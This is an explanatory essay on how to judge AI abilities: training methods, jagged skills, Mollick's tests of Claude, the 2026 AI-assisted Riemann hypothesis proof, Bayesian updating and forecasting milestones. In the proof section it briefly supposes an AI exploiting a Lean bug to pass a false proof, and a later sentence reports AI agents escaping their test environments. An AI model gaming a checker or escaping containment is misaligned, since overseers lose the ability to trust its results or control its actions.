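Suppose that a model starts half of its attempts with algebra, 30% by trying cases and 20% by drawing a diagram. On the training problems, algebra and trying cases both work, but diagrams don't. In the idealised theory, reinforcement eliminates diagrams and keeps the ratio between the other two strategies, so the share of algebra rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5%. If the model instead imitates a teacher that always tries cases, it ends up always trying cases. Now give it a new task that is similar enough for these habits to carry over, but on which only one strategy works:

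| Strategy that the new task requires | Chance of using it before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Trying cases | 30% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Drawing a diagram | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Imitation can therefore help a lot if the teacher's strategy suits the new task, and hurt a lot if it doesn't. It hurt Gemma more than Qwen, possibly because the teacher was itself a Qwen model. Reinforcement is safer, but it can also eliminate a strategy that another task requires.

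To check this, Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before and after reinforcement. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory predicts. But about 13% of the later answers used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Those strategies might be new, or too rare to have appeared in 16 tries.

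Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement mainly changed how likely the model was to use words that organise an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation affected many words unrelated to the task. Reinforcement also altered the model's internal representations less, but this explains only part of the gap in scores. On tasks that need little reasoning, the imitation model's representations had changed hardly more than the reinforcement model's (38.2 against 36.9 on their measure), yet the imitation model scored far lower.

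Researchers have not settled whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 33%, but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 90% to 83%. On a reasoning puzzle that the model had rarely solved before, that share rose from 34% to 51%. Either way, greater reliability is valuable to someone who needs one dependable answer.

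### Expert work and odd failures

People who can do a hard version of a task can nearly always do the easy version. But AI is often far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that people find no harder.

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) produced a jagged profile from scratch by training a small language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made several wrong moves, the first with more than 97% confidence, and lost.

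The cause was the training material. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so a million puzzles would probably not include any. Every solution passes through nearly finished boards, but the training text included only the starting board and the moves. This model was trained only on the puzzle, so its failure doesn't show what commercial systems can do. It shows that a system needs training material that resembles the cases it will face, and that an easy case can be less familiar than a hard one.

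Larger models have had gaps of this kind too. In March 2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reported results for ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on three tests that psychologists use with people. The best models matched or beat the human participants when the tests were in text, but most did worse with images. In a search for tokens hidden in boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. People, by contrast, found pattern puzzles harder in symbols than in pictures.

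Most of the tests had only 9 to 11 human participants, and newer models have replaced all ten that were tested. GPT-6.2 got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in November, so the gap may no longer exist.

The newest models are strong across a wide range of expert work. Mollick wrote in *The Overhang* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. Fable 5.1 had reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's Milan library in 3D from videos, photographs and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 books and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown.

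Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, then tried Claude Fable 5.2 on several fields for *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). The results included:

- **Hardware:** Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a games console and wrote six games for it. Everything worked first time, although Mollick knew of no public instructions.
- **Business:** It screened 22 ideas and produced a plan and a demonstration for a service that tells equipment sellers about coming public projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students.
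- **Literature:** It rebuilt a notoriously hard university course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website covering 35 major works. Mollick's checks found no major errors.

It also wrote a research paper. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than one would expect from a second-year doctoral student, according to *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

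Fable's weaknesses were in taste and judgment. The first version of the literature course was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. According to the Chinese report, Mollick also had Fable lead a team of AI agents that built 328 virtual worlds in two days. When he told it to stop building and polish what it had, the agents wrote 87,000 words of rules for themselves.

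Mollick concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. That definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and therefore most jobs. One person chose the projects, and the tests had no scoring rule or human comparison group. But literature, business and hardware have little in common, so success in all three is much better evidence of breadth than another theorem would be. The business test stopped before the hardest part because Mollick did not let Fable launch the service. Fable's estimate of the chance of success was 20 to 40%.

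METR's measurements are more systematic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development, and conclude that these are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months. METR has now added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

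A company that gives a model tasks as long as the model's time horizon should expect to reject half of the results, so the approach is workable only if the company can recognise the bad ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that, in follow-up research, agents did substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole rather than by an automatic test. The ADeLe Team objects that length is only one of a task's demands, so two tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for the same model.

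Newsroom America reports that in one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task's results are easy to check, and whether an evaluation is useful depends on what particular researchers need.

The most informative test of whether AI can do a particular job is often the part of the job with the fewest of the six features. A firm that wants AI to keep its accounts could start by giving it last year's receipts and comparing its books with the accountant's. A good match would be encouraging, but the firm would learn more by testing it on a month with missing receipts, an unusual expense and a colleague who doesn't answer the first email.

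## Decide how much to change your mind: the Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026

Anthropic had not released the Claude model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders could not test it on other work, such as a firm's accounts. They had news of one achievement, in a field that suits AI unusually well, and had to decide how much it should change their minds about what AI could do in other fields.

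### From a failed attempt to a checked proof

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result on a related question as a by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier. OpenAI's October release included a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. According to Mowshowitz, Levent Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with that release on 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November.

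The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as a statement about counting primes. We can predict the number of primes up to any number n by treating each whole number x as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, this prediction is never wrong by much more than √n. Up to a million, the prediction is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well below √n, which is 1,000.

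Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on the basis of four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics.
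2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two separate programs confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and not something that merely resembles it.
4. Several proof checkers, some by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

On the day of the announcement, Aaronson pointed out that bugs in Lean once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. He still bet that the proof would stand. The fourth check addresses most of this worry, because two of the checkers have been formally proved not to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that a check of all 175,187 files found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

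So the theorem is true, but hardly anyone can say why. Alpöge tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers with the help of several AI models. His 265-page draft of 22 November still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove.

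### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

In his letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Alpöge describes leading the early part of his collaboration with Claude. He had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, then guided the work to the corresponding real situation. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He gives one example for specialists. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials roughly take the place of whole numbers. One proof of that version, by Sergei Stepanov, uses the fact that a polynomial can be zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Ideas from the toy setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating this property with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude then suggested using √X links for a weighted count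 of primes up to X, which means a thousand operations for primes up to a million.

This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude, but it does not flatter Alpöge. If it is accurate, a model achieved the result by working with a professional number theorist who chose the direction. Häggström likewise credits "judicious and patient prompting". Claude's failure in August might show how much that guidance mattered, or just how much the models improved in three months. Either way, someone who wants a comparable result in another field should probably plan to supply their own expert.

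### What forecasters had expected

Almost nobody expected a proof in 2026. Häggström reports that days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. In July the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, so the real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still long after 2026.

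A median of 2035 still allowed for a proof in 2026. If the chance of a proof is the same every year and the median is nine years away, the chance is about 7% a year, or a little under 1% for any 40-day period. Claude did worse than this calculation. In an exchange shared by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, it put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake, as it acknowledged afterwards, was failing to consider why somebody was asking.

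The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Their forecast was wrong only in that a one-in-ten event happened, which is a much smaller error than a forecast of 2050.

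Some forecasts look worse than they were because of the rules for judging them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had earlier asked a panel whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication. His forecast may therefore turn out to be good, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that in early December the Clay Institute was still discussing whether to award the prize at all.

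Mayland gave 40% for 2030, while the median was about 20% among both the experts and the superforecasters. Early in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and this remark influenced Mayland most. He also kept in mind that problems extremely hard for people may be relatively easy for a machine. Both turned out to be good reasons for a higher number.

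By November there were even better reasons. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had worked through OpenAI's partial result, and quoted one who called its implications "staggering". At a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, somebody asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things anymore.

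### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

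Imagine someone who stopped following the news in September 2026, before OpenAI's October release, and then hears about the Riemann proof. She is unsure about two claims:

- **Fast progress:** AI is improving so quickly at hard intellectual problems that it solves many of them a decade or more before experts expect.
- **Broad expert ability:** the best AI systems are already as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer.

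All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and a reader should put in their own.

| | Fast progress | Broad expert ability |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the news | 30% | 20% |
| Odds before | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a proof by the end of 2026 if the claim is true | 20% | 12% |
| Chance of a proof by the end of 2026 if it is false | 2% | 6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 2 |
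| Odds after | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| Belief after the news | 81% | 33% |

The ratio of 10 is high because a problem that experts expect to last until 2035 or 2050 would very rarely be solved in 2026 if AI were improving only as fast as they assume. The ratio of 2 is low because a system could find the proof without broad ability. A system with expert ability at most things would probably be good at mathematics, but so might one that is excellent at tasks where a computer can check the answer and mediocre elsewhere.

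The proof was about equally surprising in both columns, since both describe one person's beliefs about the same event. Its overall probability beforehand was 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% in the first column and 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 6% in the second, or about 7% in each. Yet the first belief rose by 51 percentage points and the second by 13. A surprising event moves belief only between hypotheses under which it had different probabilities. Suppose a proof is 7% likely whether or not robots will be able to clean any kitchen by 2028. The likelihood ratio for that claim about robots is then 1, and belief in it should not change, however surprising the proof is. In reality the ratio is probably slightly above 1, because fast progress in AI would help robots too.

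The next table shows the belief after the news for other starting points and ratios.

| Belief before | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 34% |
| 20% | 33% | 56% | 71% |
| 30% | 46% | 68% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 80% | 89% | 95% | 98% |

Two people can both respond correctly to the same proof and still disagree. If they start at 5% and 50% and agree on a likelihood ratio of 10, they end at 34% and 91%. The result also depends heavily on the ratio for broad ability, and 2 could be too low or too high. Across AI models, skill at research-level physics problems and skill at professional tasks seem to be fairly strongly correlated even after adjusting for release date, which supports a higher ratio. But a stated conjecture has every feature that makes a task easy for current AI, so a narrower system could also have proved it, which supports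 a lower one. People who already knew how well public models do expert work had less to learn from the proof about breadth.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who had followed the news in October should use a smaller ratio for November, because the two successes are not independent, as Alpöge's timeline shows. Suppose the October results were five times as probable if progress is fast as if it is not. They alone would raise a belief of 30% to 68%. After such a big step toward the Riemann hypothesis, the full proof was less surprising whether or not progress is fast, so its own ratio might be only 2, which brings the belief to 81%. Someone who used a ratio of 10 both times would end at 98%, mostly by counting the same progress twice.

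There was a very large update in prediction markets on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie's observation that real-money markets put the chance of an answer before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. That requires a likelihood ratio of at least 19, meaning that traders would have to think AI was at least 19 times as likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 if P versus NP is also resolved before 2028 as if it isn't. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but also thinks the market should have been above 5% already. If the right starting point was 20%, a ratio of 4 would be enough, which is much easier to believe, so some of the apparent overreaction may be a late correction.

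### Yudkowsky's alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process might soon produce some that is. On this view, the danger is that the methods will extend to AI research, where results can also be tested.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence than AI's solutions to earlier famous problems, partly because people had named the hypothesis in advance. The earlier problems may have been ones that happened to be easy for machines. Suppose there are 20 famous problems, and AI has a 20% chance of solving each one within some period if it is generally strong at mathematics and a 10% chance if it isn't. Solving a problem named beforehand then has a likelihood ratio of 2. The chance that AI solves at least one of the 20 is 99% if it is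 strong and 88% if it isn't, so learning only that it solved "a famous problem" gives a ratio of about 1.1.

A sign named in advance can still be a poor one. Simon, Newell and Hofstadter all named chess, which computers mastered without gaining general intelligence. Yudkowsky's case depends on whether AI research is close enough to mathematics for success in mathematics to predict success in AI research.

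Much of AI research does have definite tests. Williams thinks that solving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable. Häggström adds that software engineering and cybersecurity, the two other fields in which AI has advanced enormously over the past year, also have a lot in common with AI research. But some tests in AI research are slow and expensive. A checker can verify a small step of a proof almost at once, while training a large model takes weeks and a great deal of money, so no system can learn from a million such attempts. Researchers run small experiments instead, and have to judge which results will hold at full scale. Deciding what to try is also hard to check, and METR's staff found that none of the new evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore well supported for the parts of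 AI research with quick, cheap tests, such as making a program run faster, but much less certain for the rest.

Some people have replied that the hypothesis may have been proved sooner than expected because it was easier than expected. Häggström regards such replies as mostly "cope". That seems too harsh, because an easier problem would explain part of the surprise, and there is a way to check whether it was easier. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI, and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The manuscript has about 940 pages, and Masullo says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it turns out to be right, one person could prove the hypothesis without AI in 2026, and Claude's part in proving it is weaker evidence of extraordinary ability.

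Nate Soares, another prominent advocate of AI safety, accepted the reply and used it to argue that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, radically more efficient ways to build AI may also be easier to find than expected. This is a fair point against anyone who relies on experts' sense of what is difficult. But it is a reason to be less sure how hard those discoveries are, not to conclude that they are easy.

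### If the ability stops at mathematics and code

Williams uses the example of wedding planning to raise the broader possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

A strong version of this was already hard to defend in November, when Mollick got good work in literature, business and hardware from a public Claude model. A weaker version, in which AI is less dependable where nobody can check the answer, fits the evidence well. The proof is little help in choosing between the two versions, and testing the unreleased model on weddings would have helped more than having it prove a second theorem.

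Even the strong version would do little to rebut Yudkowsky. An AI that was brilliant at mathematics and code but useless at everything else could still speed up AI research, and a later system might not have the same limits. Williams treats both as open possibilities, and a person can reasonably think that Claude is bad at planning weddings and still think that AI is very dangerous.

Others draw broader or narrower conclusions from the proof. Yates expects us to look back on it as the moment when AI overtook people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, describes AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. djbinder's description is easier to defend because it covers only the part of mathematics where AI has been outperforming people. Research mathematics also includes choosing questions and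 explaining answers.

### A proof that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the result a triumph. They argue that a proof, in the traditional sense, is something mathematicians can understand and share. A reader who follows one has her own reasons to believe the theorem. With 17 million lines of code, she has to trust the people and programs that checked them instead. They think the flood of machine-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider what they want from a proof.

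They are right about what was missing. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and recalls a lecture in which Tao urged mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about digesting the proof.

But the gap may not last. Experts made sense of the October result within weeks. Alpöge predicted that the argument would become much simpler, "likely immediately", and the short version appeared five days later. Aaronson, however, expects human mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas. That may well be right, since 76,000 lines of Lean are still hard to read.

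For most questions about AI's abilities, it doesn't matter whether people understand the proof. A company can use a faster program that it doesn't fully understand, provided the tests are good. But the objection matters a great deal when judging whether Claude can invent new mathematics. According to Williams, Tao said in March that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they are fairly sure that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If a readable account contains such an idea, and other people can use it elsewhere, the proof will be strong evidence that AI can invent concepts. If the proof is an immense assembly of known techniques, it will be better evidence of knowledge and stamina. The chain of theta lifts sounds like a new idea, but it came out of joint work with Alpöge. Until experts have worked through the argument,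 it is sensible to keep roughly the same belief about AI's inventiveness as before.

### When a solved task stops counting

People can also make the opposite mistake and learn too little. In the AI effect, people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess, speech recognition and reading printed text all seemed to require intelligence until computers did them. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" of AI research that each success leaves the field with only the problems it hasn't solved.

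In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complained of a "shell game" of this kind in September, after AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and AI agents had escaped from their test environments. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics said they would start to worry when exactly such things happened. Now some of them say that nobody ever doubted AI could do this, and name some new achievement that would really change their minds. Aaronson proposes imagining that the news of the past few weeks had been sent back twenty years, and asking whether you would have agreed then that it looked like the start of runaway AI progress. He says that he would have, and that nobody may take their answer back.

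The test is useful for catching people who have forgotten what they used to believe, but it is too strict as a rule for what to believe now. Hofstadter expected in 1979 that a program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. If he had heard then about Deep Blue's victory, he would have wrongly concluded that it was generally intelligent, and he would have been right to change his mind after learning how it worked. We should hold people to their predictions about when something will happen, but they can change their opinion of what it would mean if they have a good reason. Aaronson's case is stronger than Hofstadter's was in one respect, because the old sceptics named several quite different warning signs and more than one of them has appeared.

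These questions help to tell a fair revision from an evasion:

1. Did the person give the reason for discounting the success before it happened?
2. Is the reason a fact about how the system succeeded, or only that it succeeded?
3. Would the person have treated a failure as evidence?
4. Has the person admitted which of their predictions was wrong?

The illustrative example puts numbers on the third. The proof raises the belief in fast progress from 30% to 81%, so if 2026 had ended without a proof, that belief would have had to fall, to about 26%. The fall is small because nobody expected a proof, but it can't be zero. Someone who thinks a proof would have been no evidence about AI can't consistently have treated Claude's failure in August as evidence that AI was weak.

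Downgrading chess as evidence of general AI capability passes most of this test if the reason is that Deep Blue could do nothing else, but fails if the reason is that Deep Blue "only" calculated, an objection McDermott rightly rejected.

Marcus's record is mixed. In September 2024, according to Häggström, he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that the company aimed to have AI solve the Riemann hypothesis. Two years later AI had helped to prove it, and anyone who shared his view should now put less trust in their sense of how fast AI is improving at mathematics. But he was already arguing before the proof that success where answers can be checked may not carry over to other work. He made that argument in October about OpenAI's results, and it concerns how the systems succeed, so he can fairly keep it while giving up his view of how fast they are improving.

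The mathematician Daniel Litt made this easier for himself by writing down beforehand what would prove him wrong, which left little to argue about when it happened. In March 2025 he posted a mocking thread about inflated predictions for AI ("It'll be the flower too"), and the discussion led to a bet on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt had conceded by August 2026.

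## Choose milestones for a forecast

Litt could concede his bet gracefully because he had said in advance what would count. Anyone who forecasts AI also has to pick an achievement in advance, give it a probability, and decide what its arrival would mean for the things they care about. The olympiad gold medal was one of the most popular choices, and the forecasts of it show what can go wrong.

### How forecasters did on the gold medal

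In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

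These people did not underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had disagreed with Yudkowsky about the same medal. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of gold in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at 8%, and the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought gold unlikely, so the result is weak evidence about whose view of AI is better. By Christiano's scoring, Yudkowsky's credibility would double relative to Christiano's if an AI won gold, and Christiano's would rise by a tenth if none did. Christiano agreed with a commenter that even this might be too much, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question for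 long.

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. To be consistent, he also had to lower it if no AI won gold, but only to about 24%, because he already expected that outcome. He added that he would raise it less if the winner could not solve the hardest problems. That happened in 2025, so by his own rule the medal justified a smaller increase.

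The tournament offers little reason to trust people's forecasts of the more distant future because they were right about the medal. Accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks.

### Hard for people, hard for machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very difficult to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He explained this, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so we do these things without noticing how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it impressive because we are not very good at it. How hard a task feels to us is therefore a poor measure of how hard it would be for a machine.

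Experts on AI make this mistake too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. They therefore expected the theorems in the 2040s at the earliest, but AI was proving them within three years of the survey.

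A set of forecasts from January 2026 shows the same unevenness. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) chose two tasks in each of five areas, one that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and one with about a 20% chance. Its author scored them on 13 August:

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
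| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over 10 minutes | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |

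A forecaster who tracked only mathematics would have thought AI was far ahead of schedule, while one who tracked only logistics would have thought it was about on time. The author also admits to choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify. That favours AI, so even this list probably makes progress look broader than it is.

Moravec's paradox is a reason to ignore human difficulty when choosing a milestone and to look instead at the features that favour AI, such as results that are easy to check. It does not mean that whatever people find easy is hard for machines. Computers now transcribe speech very well, and many tasks are easy for both or hard for both, but people don't mention those because they aren't surprising.

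### A famous target attracts effort

The psychologist Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it (Campbell's law). The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control (Goodhart's law). With a milestone, the regularity is the link between the famous task and the other abilities that usually go with it. A developer can break that link by training a system for the task itself.

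Naming a milestone can also make it happen sooner. Christiano noted that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, because few people had invested in it. A forecast based on progress during years of little investment will predict too late a date if the prize leads companies to invest in the problem.

By aiming at the olympiad, developers probably changed the date of the medal more than they weakened it as evidence of broader ability. Their models were producing research mathematics fifteen months after the 2025 medals, so the skill carried over at least that far. Chess is a clearer example of a milestone that lost its value as evidence, because the winning method could do little else.

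Practical milestones have a different problem, which is that using AI changes what they measure. The Second Thoughts blog post *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers measuring AI by the share of open requests for improvement that it can resolve in public software projects. Suppose a project has 1,000 requests and AI learns to handle 600 of them. People will use it to clear those 600, and its score on the remaining 400 will be zero. The post calls such milestones "self-polluting". One remedy is to measure the share of closed requests that AI resolved alone. This can't be used to test a new model, but it measures how much work AI is doing.

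### Rules that let the wrong system win

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) asked forecasters to predict when a single system would pass four tests. The system must do well in a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns, answer the mathematics section of the SAT from pictures of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

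It helps that these four tests have little to do with each other, but a developer could still satisfy the rules by training one network on exactly these tasks, even if the system were useless for anything else. Nobody has done this, and the rules have instead proved too strict. Blockchain News reports a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick in which various models had between them passed every test except the Atari game, which dates from 1984. That one test kept the question about general AI open months after language models had become useful for a great deal of office work.

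Metaculus has a harder question about "general AI", which also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. According to a copy of the rules on Longterm Wiki, the system must "reliably pass" a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, but a single demonstration is enough. These standards are very different, because a system that fools the judges only one time in five is unreliable but has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

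The olympiad bet also left some terms unsettled. It borrowed its conditions from a public challenge that required developers to release the AI's code before the contest. Yudkowsky objected that this rule could disqualify a system that clearly had the ability, and he reworded his prediction to say that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's version was about an AI built before the contest. He eventually agreed that the associated prediction market should resolve to yes, but less friendly bettors could have had a long dispute over the difference in wording.

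One commenter on the bet, who had served on the jury of another elite contest, pointed out that the five easiest problems in the 2015 olympiad were all of kinds that suit a machine. A specialised program might therefore have scored 35 points without being close to solving the hardest problem. In 2025, language models won gold with 35 points and did not solve the hardest problem.

### When the date is for something else

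Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) define it differently, though people often compare them as if they were all about the same event. The dates below come from different groups at different times, but the definitions probably explain much of the spread.

| What has to happen | Forecasters | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests for "weakly general" AI | Metaculus users, 2026 | September 2027 |
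| One system passes the harder tests, including the model car | Metaculus users, 2026 | November 2030 |
| Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters and experts, spring 2026 | 2047 and 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |

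AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before all occupations could be fully automated. That gap is very hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it, but respondents who were asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem more remote. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities put an even chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years put it 17 years away. A forecaster can catch some of these inconsistencies by answering the same question both ways.

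The researchers were also predicting when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the phrase "achieved and made public" for an earlier survey. Outsiders can observe when a task has been achieved and made public, but they usually have to guess when it became feasible. The two dates may be years apart if no lab thinks the task is worth the effort.

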